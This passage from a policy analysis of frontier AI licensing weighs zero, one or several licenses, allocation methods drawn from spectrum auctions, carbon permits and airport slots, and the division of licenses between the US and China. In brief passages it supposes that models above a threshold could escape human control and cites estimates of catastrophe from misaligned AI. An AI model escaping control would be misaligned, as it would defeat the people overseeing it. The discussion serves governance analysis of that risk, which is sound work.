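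Merging Western projects would also reduce racing between them, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, regulators can slow down separate companies, and companies sometimes compete to look safer. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. The merged project would have more computing power and might build a large enough lead to slow down later. But it might be bureaucratic, and China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal American models.

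Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they are very unsure. They could change their minds if, for example, they saw evidence that governments can't protect several projects or regulate the race between them. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher could accept all their other arguments and still prefer a single project, because who runs a project matters less if nobody can control the AI it builds.

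They think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. In one of their good versions, several projects need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI, which is close to a frontier licensing system with a handful of license holders.

### The case for zero

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, would issue no frontier licenses for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

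Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP but almost five years to reach 10^24, so a few hidden chips would not be enough for a large illegal run.

The treaty would also ban some AI research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the training limit outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, so a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be trained within the limit in a little over four years.

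Nobody would get an exemption, unlike in the plan for a single international consortium. The reasoning is that the danger comes from the AI, whoever builds it. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to make superintelligence safe. An exempt project would be as dangerous as any other if models above a threshold could escape human control. If the models couldn't escape, other countries would ask why they weren't allowed to build them too.

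This argument is convincing if safety is impossible with current knowledge. It is weaker if safety depends on time and effort, because a single project without rivals could spend more of both. Scher and colleagues would themselves lift the ban eventually, perhaps after decades. Possible conditions include years of success in alignment research, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. A plan could therefore start with no licenses and later allow one.

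A ban has serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that it would prevent useful new AI, end the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, since governments would track chips and researchers. They think avoiding even a 10% chance of extinction justifies these drawbacks. They also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty did not exist in 2025.

### Choosing between the numbers

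Each answer depends on a different assumption:

| Number of licenses | Assumption it depends on |
|---|---|
| Zero | Nobody can yet build more capable AI safely, and governments can stop everyone from trying |
| One | Racing and repeated risks are more dangerous than a monopoly on the most powerful AI |
| Two | Each holder can see what the other is doing, and both prefer restraint to a race |
| Three to five | The authority can enforce a common pace, and extra holders add little risk once it does |
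| No cap | The entry criteria make each holder so safe that the number hardly matters |

Issuing a single license removes legal rivals, but it ends the race only if governments can detect illegal ones. It is also the hardest choice to reverse, because the holder could become powerful enough to resist new competitors. The case for a single license is stronger if the holder is allowed only to train and test models, while other companies sell them.

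Issuing two licenses would preserve a rival that could expose abuses, and would provide more than half the price benefit of full competition. It may also appeal to negotiators because there are two leading AI powers. But two holders can still race. The risk is 42% in the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues and 53% in Gan's scenario. Two holders could also collude easily. In the Cournot example, they would earn 800 each instead of 711 if they agreed to charge the monopoly price.

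With three to five licenses, customers would get most of the benefits of competition, and no single company's failure or refusal would leave a government without a supplier. This range looks like the best compromise if the authority can enforce limits on pace. Without those limits it looks much worse, since Gan's estimate of the risk rises to 75% or more and the repeated-risk calculation gives a risk of up to 9.6%.

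Having no cap would avoid arbitrary refusals and make little difference at first, because so few developers qualify. The danger would grow as training became cheaper and more developers qualified. Twenty holders with an independent 2% risk each would bring the total risk to 33%. The authority could tighten the criteria as the number of holders grew, but to keep the total at 2%, each of five holders would have to stay below 0.4%, and each of twenty below 0.1%. Current tests can't measure risks that small, so an authority that wanted to limit the total would still need a cap.

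## Choosing the first holders among incumbents and newcomers

When more developers qualify than the cap allows, the licensing authority has to choose among them. Governments have faced the same problem with radio frequencies, pollution permits and airport slots, and have mostly used four procedures:

- Grandfathering gives licenses to companies already active when the rules begin, usually for free.
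- A comparative contest gives them to the applicants that judges score highest on published criteria. American regulators held these as formal hearings, and the telecom industry calls them beauty contests.
- An auction gives them to the highest bidders. In a uniform-price auction, every winner pays the highest losing bid.
- A lottery draws the winners at random from everyone who qualifies.

### Six applicants for three licenses

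Suppose a treaty allows three licenses and six developers apply.

| Applicant | Value of a license to it ($ billion) | Safety score out of ten | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | Yes |
| B | 80 | 8 | Yes |
| C | 60 | 4 | Yes |
| D | 50 | 9 | No |
| E | 30 | 7 | No |
| F | 10 | 9 | No |

Grandfathering gives the licenses to A, B and C. A uniform-price auction does too, because those three can bid the most. In the auction, each pays $50 billion, the amount of D's losing bid, for a total of $150 billion. The holders' average safety score is 5.7 either way.

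If the authority requires a score of at least 7 before anyone may bid, A and C drop out. B, D and E then outbid F and pay $10 billion each. The auction raises only $30 billion, but the average score rises to 8. B, D and F would win a contest judged on safety alone. A lottery among all six would give each a 50% chance, although A, B and C could buy the licenses from the winners if the treaty allowed resale.

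In this example, the entry rule matters more than the procedure. Replacing grandfathering with an auction moves $150 billion from companies to the public but leaves the licenses with the same three developers. Requiring the minimum score replaces two of them. In *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study of American radio licenses for the Congressional Budget Office, Bazelon, Beider and Moore similarly thought that which frequencies were sold and who could bid for them affected the outcome more than the type of auction did.

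The authority could recover some of the lost money with a reserve price, the lowest bid it will accept. At a reserve of $25 billion, B, D and E would still buy and the auction would raise $75 billion.

A would try to reverse its exclusion. If it raised its score to 7, then A, B and D would win at a price of $30 billion each, and A would be $70 billion better off. It could therefore afford to spend up to $70 billion either on becoming safer, as the authority wants, or on influencing the people who set the test.

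The usual argument for auctions is also weaker for AI. *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (Kwerel and Strack 2001), a paper by two staff members of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that the highest bidder is generally the company that can best give customers the services they want. But an AI developer may bid more because it plans to spend less on safety. If two developers expect the same income and one plans to spend $20 billion less on precautions, it can bid $20 billion more for the license. An auction without strict entry criteria would favor that developer.

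Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests requiring developers to buy tradable permits for the computing power used in high-stakes training runs. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Suppose a run needs 100 permits before any adjustment, at $10 million each. A developer with a risk multiplier of 0.8 would pay $800 million, and one with a multiplier of 1.5 would pay $1.5 billion. This gives every developer a reason to keep improving, whereas a minimum score of 7 gives no reward for scoring higher. However, a rich developer could pay the extra $700 million and stay dangerous, so the multiplier should be used together with a minimum standard.

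### American radio licenses

The United States tried hearings, lotteries and auctions to assign much the same kind of license. Comparative hearings had been the main method since the Radio Act of 1927, and in the early 1980s the FCC used a simplified version for the first cellular telephone licenses. The FCC received nearly 200 applications, according to RCR Wireless News' *Cellular licenses*, and the hearings for the 30 largest markets took more than two years. With so many competent applicants, small differences could decide the result. The winner in Los Angeles had proposed 24 cells and a rival had proposed 23, according to RCR Wireless News.

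Hearings also waste money. If five applicants each have a 20% chance of a license worth $10 billion, each could justify spending up to $2 billion on lawyers, consultants and lobbyists. Together they could spend the full $10 billion. In an auction, the winner pays the government instead.

The FCC then turned to lotteries, which attracted speculators because winners could resell their licenses. Bazelon and colleagues report more than 5,000 applications for one group of 30 licenses, and some winners made tens of millions of dollars by luck. The economist Paul Milgrom, quoted by Penn State, wrote that real phone companies then had to negotiate with the speculators, which delayed nationwide service.

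Much of this failure came from loose entry rules. A frontier AI lottery open only to the five to eight developers that meet the lenient criteria would not attract thousands of speculators, and it would be harder to corrupt than a contest. But governments would probably not let a lottery shut down their country's leading AI company.

Congress authorized spectrum auctions in 1993. Milgrom and other economists designed a format in which bidding on all the licenses stays open until nobody makes a new bid on any of them. A company that is outbid in Chicago can therefore switch to Detroit, or keep bidding until it has the group of cities it needs. The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten paging licenses for $617 million after 47 rounds, according to the FCC's *Completed Spectrum Auctions*. By 2014 the FCC had raised almost $121 billion from 101 auctions, according to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings'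 *Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2020*. The FCC (1999) told Congress that auctions were also faster, taking 233 days on average, compared with 412 for lotteries and 720 for hearings.

The worst problems came from an attempt to help newcomers. In 1995 and 1996 the FCC held the C block auction, which was open only to small businesses and other favored groups. Winners could pay 10% at the start and only interest on the rest for six years. On these easy terms they bid $1.35 per person for each megahertz, over two and a half times the price in the previous auction of similar licenses. Two bidders defaulted immediately. The second-largest winner, Pocket Communications, later filed for bankruptcy protection owing the government more than $1 billion. Not all the bidders were really small, because large companies could supply up to 85% of a bidder's equity.

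An AI treaty could easily repeat these mistakes. A newcomer that borrowed heavily to buy its license might cut its safety budget to make the payments, and an incumbent could use a newcomer as a front to get a second license. A better treaty would reserve a license for newcomers, check who controls them and demand payment in full.

### Europe's mobile licenses

In 2000 and 2001, European governments sold similar licenses for third-generation (3G) mobile networks but got different results. The table combines figures from Klemperer's *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (2001) and the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

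| Auction | Licenses sold | Bidders | Revenue per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, March–April 2000 | 5 | 13 | €650 |
| Netherlands, July 2000 | 5 | 6 | €170 |
| Germany, July–August 2000 | 6 | 7 | €615 |
| Italy, October 2000 | 5 | 6 | €211 |
| Austria, November 2000 | 6 | 6 | About €100 |
| Switzerland, November–December 2000 | 4 | 4 | €20 |
| Denmark, September 2001 | 4 | 5 | €95 |

Some of the variation reflects falling enthusiasm for 3G, especially by 2001. But Klemperer estimates that every auction held in 2000 could have raised over €300 per head, and blames poor design for much of the shortfall. He has an interest in that explanation because he was the main auction theorist advising the British government, though he also predicted the Dutch failure.

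Britain had four existing operators and sold five licenses, so at least one had to go to a newcomer, and nine newcomers bid. The Netherlands copied the British rules but had five existing operators for its five licenses. Newcomers could see that the existing operators would outbid them, and only one took part. Denmark also had as many operators as licenses, but it used sealed bids, so a newcomer could hope to win if an existing operator bid too low. One newcomer won, pushing out an existing operator, and revenue was almost double most forecasts.

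A frontier AI auction could go wrong as the Dutch one did. Five developers clearly pass the lenient entry criteria today, so an auction of five licenses would give newcomers little reason to bid. Offering six would guarantee one newcomer a license. If the authority wanted no more than five, it could use sealed bids or reserve one license for a developer outside the leading group.

Other countries held contests. Spain awarded four licenses this way in March 2000 and raised €13 per head, a fiftieth of what Britain raised per head that spring. The Spanish government soon considered an extra levy to recover some of the lost revenue, according to RCR Wireless News.

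Ten groups applied for Sweden's four 3G licenses, and the judges rejected Telia, the former state monopoly, for failing to meet requirements on coverage and capacity. The Irish Times' *‘Surprise’ as Telia misses out on award of licence* notes that no other former European monopoly had failed to win a license in its own country. The winners had each promised to cover more than 99% of the population by the end of 2003 (at least 8.86 million people, according to Ericsson). In 2002 one of them, Orange, asked for three more years (Times Higher Education, 2002). It then decided not to build a network, and agreed to sell its license to a company that Telia's successor owned jointly with another winner, according to RCR Wireless News' *Swedish 3G license holder takes on second license* (2004).

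The Swedish judges were independent enough to turn down the strongest incumbent, but they chose winners based on promises that nobody could check at the time. An AI contest would have the same weakness if it gave points for future safety spending. To avoid this, the authority could score only what applicants have already done, or require each winner to pay a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks a promise. A $1 billion deposit would discourage applicants from promising a level of security they could not deliver.

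### Free permits and windfall profits

The European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005, shows who gains when governments give valuable permits away. Companies need a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. E3G's *No more free lunch* explains that until 2012 companies received most of their free permits through grandfathering.

Power companies still charged customers for carbon permits they had received for free. If a coal plant emits 0.9 tons per megawatt-hour and a one-ton permit sells for €20, the company gives up €18 per megawatt-hour by using permits instead of selling them, so it will generate power only if the price covers that loss. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), in *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector*, estimated that German and Dutch power prices rose by 60 to 100% of the carbon cost. Here, customers would pay €10.80 to €18 more per megawatt-hour,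 and a company with free permits would not have to spend any of that on permits.

Point Carbon (2008) estimated that these windfall profits would total €23 billion to €71 billion in five countries between 2008 and 2012. The real figure was probably lower, because the estimate assumed permit prices of €21 to €32 and prices later fell well below that. From 2013 the EU generally made power companies buy their permits at auction. A study described in CE Delft's *Delaying the phase out of free EU ETS allowances* (2026) found no evidence that this changed power producers' pricing overall. Free permits had therefore cost governments a great deal of revenue while doing little for customers.

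A company that received an AI license free would probably still charge as much for its models as customers were willing to pay. Kwerel and Strack made the same argument about phone companies, and found that those with free licenses charged no less than those that had bought theirs.

Supporters of free permits worry that companies would move abroad if they had to pay. For this reason, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes free allowances for the computation used to run AI models. It would give more to companies with many users, such as OpenAI, than to smaller ones, such as Harvey AI, so that the larger companies would not have to turn customers away. The risk of relocation is a good reason for free permits in a national scheme, but a weaker one under a treaty that covers every country able to host a large data center.

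*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes Plan A, a scenario by Larsen and others in which governments sell permits for computing power and robots to the highest bidders. The public would receive the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would pay before they built anything, so the charge would be harder to avoid than a later tax on profits.

### Airport slots

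Airlines at busy airports need slots, which are rights to take off or land at particular times. An airline can keep a slot indefinitely if it uses the slot at least 80% of the time each season. For a weekly flight over a 30-week season, that means flying at least 24 times. Otherwise the slot goes back into a pool.

Head for Points (2023) reports that historic rights cover 99% of takeoff and landing slots at Heathrow and 98% at Gatwick. At least half of the remainder must go to new entrants, but at Heathrow that guarantees them only about 0.5% of slots. JetBlue, an American airline, had to split its London flights between the two airports, which raised its costs. Newcomers could try to buy slots, but Air Freight News' *UK airport reforms threaten British Airways grip at Heathrow* reports that slots can cost tens of millions of pounds. The Department for Transport's *Airport slot reform consultation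 impact assessment* adds that incumbents may be reluctant to sell to competitors.

The airlines reply that secure slots let them plan and invest. International Airlines Group (2026), which owns British Airways, also argues that expensive slots don't prove that airlines make excessive profits. It gives the example of English farms, which are worth £2.5 million on average but have a median return on capital of about zero. This is a fair point about an airline that bought its slots at the market price, but not about one that got them free and could sell them and keep the money. If AI licenses can be sold, most of the license rent will likewise go to the first holders, because later buyers will pay for it up front in the purchase price.

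A use-it-or-lose-it rule would be dangerous for AI. Such a rule gives airlines a reason to fly half-empty planes to keep their airport slots, and British ministers proposed relaxing it temporarily in June 2026, amid concern about fuel supplies (Parallel Parliament's *Draft Airports Slot Allocation (Alleviation of Usage Requirements) Regulations 2026 Debate* (2026)). A developer that had to use 80% of its permitted computing power to keep its license would have a similar reason to start training runs it would otherwise postpone out of caution. To stop companies from hoarding licenses, the authority could instead charge an annual fee that stays the same whether or not the holder trains anything.

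### The case for incumbents

The leading developers have staff who know how to train and test frontier models, and they have the chips to do it. A newcomer would need time to buy or rent a comparable number of chips. Refusing the leading developers a license would also leave their existing resources outside the regime, where a state that had not signed the treaty might try to recruit their researchers or steal their chips and model weights.

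Incumbents already have some security, though perhaps not enough to stop a leading intelligence service. A newcomer could design its data center from the start to keep out such a service.

The best argument for including incumbents is political. In the six-applicant example, A and C would lose licenses worth $160 billion to them if they were excluded, and they could spend a large part of that sum trying to defeat the treaty. When Telia failed to win a license in Sweden, it immediately said it would appeal. The United States is also unlikely to sign an agreement that closes its leading companies. OpenAI has supported licensing, including in Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate, quoted in *Certified Safe* (2024), but it may have expected to receive a license.

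### The case against incumbents

Grandfathering rewards the companies that raced hardest. A developer that delayed a training run to improve its security would have a weaker claim to a license than a rival that went ahead. Companies in other industries would also learn to prepare for regulation by expanding before it arrives.

Giving the first licenses to incumbents would also fix today's leaders in place, even though the leaders in AI change quickly. A rule that admitted only companies active at the end of 2020 would have excluded Anthropic, which was founded later and is now one of the leaders. Heathrow shows how long such a rule can protect incumbents when nobody can add capacity. Christoph warns that this becomes harder to avoid the longer governments wait, because concentration makes reform more difficult.

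Incumbents therefore have a good claim to extra time, though not much of one to a free license. The treaty could let them keep operating for a year while they tried to meet the entry criteria, and then make them compete for licenses. The FCC struck a more generous compromise in 1994, when it set aside licenses in New York, Los Angeles and Washington for three companies that had pioneered the technology, but charged them a price based on what rivals paid for equivalent licenses. An AI treaty could likewise reserve licenses for two qualified incumbents, auction the rest, and base the incumbents' price on the winning bids. The incumbents would keep their businesses, and the public would still get most of the license rent.

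### The rush before a cut-off date

Suppose negotiators announce in January that any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP by the end of December will receive a license. A developer would gain from spending about $140 million on such a run if it raised its chance of getting a $10 billion license by more than 1.4 percentage points. The run takes about a month with 100,000 chips, so even a late entrant could meet the deadline. The treaty would therefore start by causing a burst of the dangerous training it was meant to slow down, with little time for testing.

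The rush would be worse if the licenses went to the five developers with the largest models, because each would have to guess how much its rivals were spending and try to spend more.

A retrospective cut-off date removes most of the incentive to rush training runs to qualify for a license. If negotiators announce in June that only models finished by the previous January 1 count, a new run can't help a developer qualify. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty used a cut-off of January 1, 1967, to define its nuclear-weapon states.

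The cutoff date works only if developers believe it will hold. If they see even a 2% chance that negotiators will move it to a later date, the chance of winning a $10 billion license is worth $200 million in expectation, still more than the training run costs. Developers may also start runs before any announcement if they think talks are coming. Negotiators should therefore set the date in their first public statement and refuse to renegotiate it.

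An early cut-off date has the drawback of relying on old information. A mid-2025 date with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute would have admitted OpenAI and xAI, possibly Anthropic, and perhaps nobody else. Because public compute estimates are uncertain, the authority would also need the developers' training records.

Choosing a condition that is safe to rush toward can also limit the harm. If applicants had to pass an outside security test by December, they would rush to protect their model weights in the months before the deadline.

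### Signs of a captured contest or a collusive auction

A licensing contest is suspect if the criteria change after the applicants are known, or if the winning margin is tiny. Suppose one applicant scores 9 for safety and 6 for experience, and another scores 7 and 9. If safety counts for 65% of the total and experience for the rest, the first wins by 7.95 to 7.70. If safety counts for 55%, the second wins by 7.90 to 7.65. An official who can adjust the weights after seeing the scores can therefore give the license to either applicant. The authority should publish the weights before applications open, and an auditor should check how large a change in the weights would change the winner.

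Companies can also capture the design of an auction. Hong Kong planned a 3G auction much like Denmark's until its incumbents lobbied for open bidding, and then only four bidders entered for four licenses. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) acknowledges this kind of lobbying but expects it to do more damage under other allocation methods. It also warns that a long delay between announcing an auction and holding it gives companies time to collude.

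Collusion often leaves visible signs. In Switzerland's spectrum auction, the number of bidders fell from nine to four in the week before the sale, partly through joint bids. One of the largest bidders in Germany ended several bids with the digit 6, which observers took as an offer to stop once six companies remained. A Dutch incumbent threatened to sue the only newcomer if it kept bidding, and the newcomer withdrew. Austria's largest operator told reporters before the auction that it would be satisfied with two of the twelve blocks of spectrum if its rivals did the same.

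A low price alone doesn't show whether a license auction had too little competition or too little demand. Belgium and Greece each sold three licenses at the reserve price in 2001, but both failed to sell a fourth, so the price was probably low because nobody else wanted one. Share prices can help distinguish the two cases. Swisscom's share price rose sharply when the number of bidders for the four Swiss licenses fell from five to four, because investors now expected it to pay much less for a license.

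Strict entry criteria make collusion easier by reducing the number of bidders. With a minimum score of 7 in the six-applicant example, B, D and E pay $30 billion in total only because F is bidding against them. F expects to lose, so it would gain from accepting almost any payment to stay out. Without F or a reserve price, the other three would pay nothing for their licenses. AI companies could hide the payment to F in an ordinary contract for computing power, since some already rent chips from their competitors.

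The authority could require bidders to disclose these contracts and ban joint bids by applicants that qualify separately. Sealed bids would make it harder for bidders to signal to each other or punish a company for breaking a secret agreement. Britain also kept the right to cancel its auction if too few bidders remained. Switzerland did not, and when its government tried to change the rules, the four remaining bidders successfully argued that it was legally bound to go ahead.

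## Dividing licenses between the United States, China and other powers

The United States and China would want to know how many licenses their own developers could win before anyone held an auction or a contest. A treaty that lacked one of them would not cover the main race. The five developers that clearly pass the lenient criteria are all American, so a treaty without the United States would cover none of them. If China stayed out, its developers could catch up while the American ones held back.

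*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates that a country six months behind would take 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader's work, so its own progress slows when the leader stops. In this model, some safety rules that slow only the leader raise worldwide risk, because the two countries may end up level when their AI systems are most dangerous.

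### Where the talks stand

The United States and China are discussing AI risks, but they have announced nothing about who may develop frontier models. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another AI dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua (2026), in *Urgent*). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

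Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, also expected the countries to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

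Trump and Xi met on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on safety guardrails, without describing them, and noted that Washington had tightened chip export limits just before the meeting. Negotiators trying to divide licenses would have almost no existing agreement to build on.

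### Four keys for dividing six licenses

Suppose a treaty allows six licenses. Negotiators could divide them by at least four keys:

| Key | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers for the three groups | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of computing power | 4 or 5 | 1 | 1 or 0 |
| Developers that clearly pass the lenient criteria today | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| One per state, for six named states | 1 | 1 | 4 |

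Each method of dividing licenses favors some states over others. An equal split would force the United States to refuse at least three of its five qualifying developers. Allocating licenses by the number of qualifying developers would give China none, though it could gain two if Alibaba and Z.ai published adequate safety frameworks. This method would also reward a country for splitting one company into two. One license per state would give China as many as the United States, but both could probably get more from a deal between themselves.

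Computing power is harder to fake than a count of companies, but negotiators would have to decide which country it belongs to. An American company's data center in Norway could count toward either country's share. A formula based on future shares would encourage governments to buy chips before each count, so the treaty should use figures from before the talks began.

### How rounding moves a license

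Suppose, purely for illustration, that the United States has 75% of the world's computing power, China has 15% and everyone else has 10%. Six licenses can't be divided exactly in these proportions, and two methods that parliaments use to allocate seats round the shares differently.

The largest-remainder method works as follows:

1. Multiply each share by six. This gives 4.5 for the United States, 0.9 for China and 0.6 for the rest.
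2. Give each party the whole number in its result. The United States gets four licenses and the others get none.
3. Give the two remaining licenses to the parties with the largest fractions. These are China (0.9) and the rest (0.6), so the final division is 4, 1 and 1.

The D'Hondt method divides each share by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the licenses to the six highest results:

| Divide by | United States | China | Everyone else |
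|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **75** | **15** | 10 |
| 2 | **37.5** | 7.5 | 5 |
| 3 | **25** | 5 | 3.3 |
| 4 | **18.75** | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 5 | **15** | 3 | 2 |

The six highest results, shown in bold, give a division of 5, 1 and 0. D'Hondt tends to favor large parties. With these shares, the rest of the world would not get a license until the authority issued nine.

If a license is worth $10 billion, the choice of method alone moves $10 billion from the rest of the world to the United States. Other details matter just as much:

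- **Measurement.** If the American share were 76% and the rest's share 9%, the largest-remainder method would also give 5, 1 and 0. No estimate of the world's computing power is accurate to one percentage point.
- **Grouping.** If the rest of the world negotiated as two groups with 5% each, both would have a remainder of 0.3. The United States, with 0.5, would take the license they could have had together.
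- **A guaranteed minimum.** Suppose each party first gets one license and the formula divides only the other three. The largest-remainder method then gives totals of 3, 2 and 1, while D'Hondt gives 4, 1 and 1.

Under the largest-remainder method, a party can also lose a license when the cap rises. Suppose the United States and China each have a weight of 42.5% and the rest has 15%. With three licenses, each party gets one. With four, the United States and China get two each and the rest gets none. Raising the cap never causes a party to lose a license under D'Hondt, so that method is safer if the cap may change.

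Negotiators could easily work out which countries would get the most licenses under each formula before choosing one, so their arguments about formulas would really be about licenses. It might be quicker to negotiate each country's number of licenses directly and write it into the treaty, as the naval powers did with warship tonnage in 1922.

### The 5:5:3 ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships and battlecruisers of five countries by total tonnage. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons each.

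Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic telegrams and learned that it would settle for 60%, so the American negotiators held out. Japan accepted 60%, and in return the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for them to attack Japan.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped an expensive battleship race. Its signatories scrapped many ships, including some still under construction, and built almost no new battleships for over a decade. But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the signatories competed in building those instead. A treaty that licensed only the largest AI training runs could push developers toward runs just below the threshold.

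Many Japanese naval officers thought 60% was too little to defend the country and resented the ratio as a mark of inferiority. A second treaty in 1930 gave Japan better terms for some smaller ships but did not satisfy the officers. In 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit as the United States and Britain. Both countries refused, and in December Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave.

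R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* uses this history to argue that the United States should talk to China but not sign any agreement. It says the other navies had been shaped by years of complying with limits that Japan no longer accepted. Compliance only partly explains American weakness, because the United States had not built all the ships the treaty allowed, and Congress did not authorize a fleet of full treaty size until 1934. The notice period also gave the other countries time to respond.

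R Street's other objection is that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". Training compute is the closest equivalent, but the same amount of compute trains a much better model each year, whereas a ton of battleship in 1934 was still roughly comparable to a ton in 1922. A fixed compute limit could therefore benefit whichever country had the better algorithms.

Licenses are also harder to divide than tonnage because they come in whole units. A 5:5:3 ratio applied to six licenses gives 2.31, 2.31 and 1.38. The largest-remainder method rounds these to two each, so the junior party gets as many as the others despite its smaller share. Negotiators who wanted an exact ratio could divide a total compute budget instead. With a budget of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year, the three parties would get 5 × 10^26, 5 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26.

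### Whether the leader gains from parity

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that governments can limit development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Verification is important to the first argument because restraint is much less attractive if the other country can cheat.

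The argument depends on how likely racing is to cause a catastrophe. In a simple example, each government values winning the race at 100, an equal agreement at 60, losing at 10 and a catastrophe at 0. If China kept racing while the United States held back, China would win unless it caused a catastrophe. With a 50% chance of catastrophe, racing would be worth 50 to China, so it would prefer the agreement. If the chance were below 40%, racing would be worth more than the agreement and China would want to cheat. At 20%, for example, racing would be worth 80.

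Above that line, Boris Babic and Brian Wong's comparison in Fortune (2026) applies: the situation is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone, and each prefers the stag if the other cooperates. Below the line, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that a one-time prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China leads to mutual sabotage, but that adding a risk of catastrophe can make cooperation possible.

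Inspections can help even when the chance of catastrophe is below the line. Suppose that chance is 20%, the United States would catch cheating in time half the time, and China's payoff when caught would be 30. Cheating would then be worth 55 to China on average, less than complying, so China would keep the agreement.

The harder objection to dividing licenses equally is that the leading country has no reason to accept it. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and, since they have a large advantage in computing power, should avoid helping China catch up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

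In the same example, suppose the United States has a 90% chance of winning a race between the two countries. Racing is worth 91 to it if there is no risk of catastrophe and about 82 if the risk is 10%, both much better than the 60 it would get from an equal agreement. The agreement is better for the United States only if the risk exceeds 34%. If the countries were evenly matched, racing would be worth at most 55, so the agreement would be better at any level of risk. Lawfare makes a similar point: the closer the race, the more sense a truce makes.

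The leader could still gain from an unequal agreement. At a 10% risk, racing is worth about 82 to the United States and 17 to China. If an agreement is worth 120 in total, a division of 90 to 30 makes both better off. But China may not believe it is so far behind. If it thinks its chances are even, it will value racing at about 50, and no division of the 120 will satisfy both sides because together they will want about 132.

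Martin and Kelly's conclusion is more convincing about restraint than about equal shares. A government that expects a high risk of catastrophe should accept an equal share even if it leads in AI, but a government that puts the risk below 10%, as Davidson and Hadshar did for misaligned AI, would probably want a larger share than its rival.

Parity in computing power also makes cheating harder to deter. In Gan's model, a country six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Even with unequal computing power, Gan's main example supports a voluntary pause for only 18.9 months, because both countries keep adding chips, which would let a secret project catch up faster. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement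 from the start. These figures depend on the payoffs the model assumes for each country, but they are a good reason to limit the growth of computing power as well as the number of licenses.

### What the two governments have said

The United States opposes strong international rules. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Trump repeated the objection in Shenzhen, where Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

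Bessent gave a narrower reason in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out that Chinese cooperation could, in theory, remove this objection. Trump's objection would remain, because it applies to international rules even if China follows them.

China has been more willing to propose international institutions. According to Just Security, its 2025 action plan made thirteen recommendations and emphasized national sovereignty and support for developing countries. China has since launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, where Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control". None of this is a licensing proposal, and the emphasis on sovereignty could conflict with inspections.

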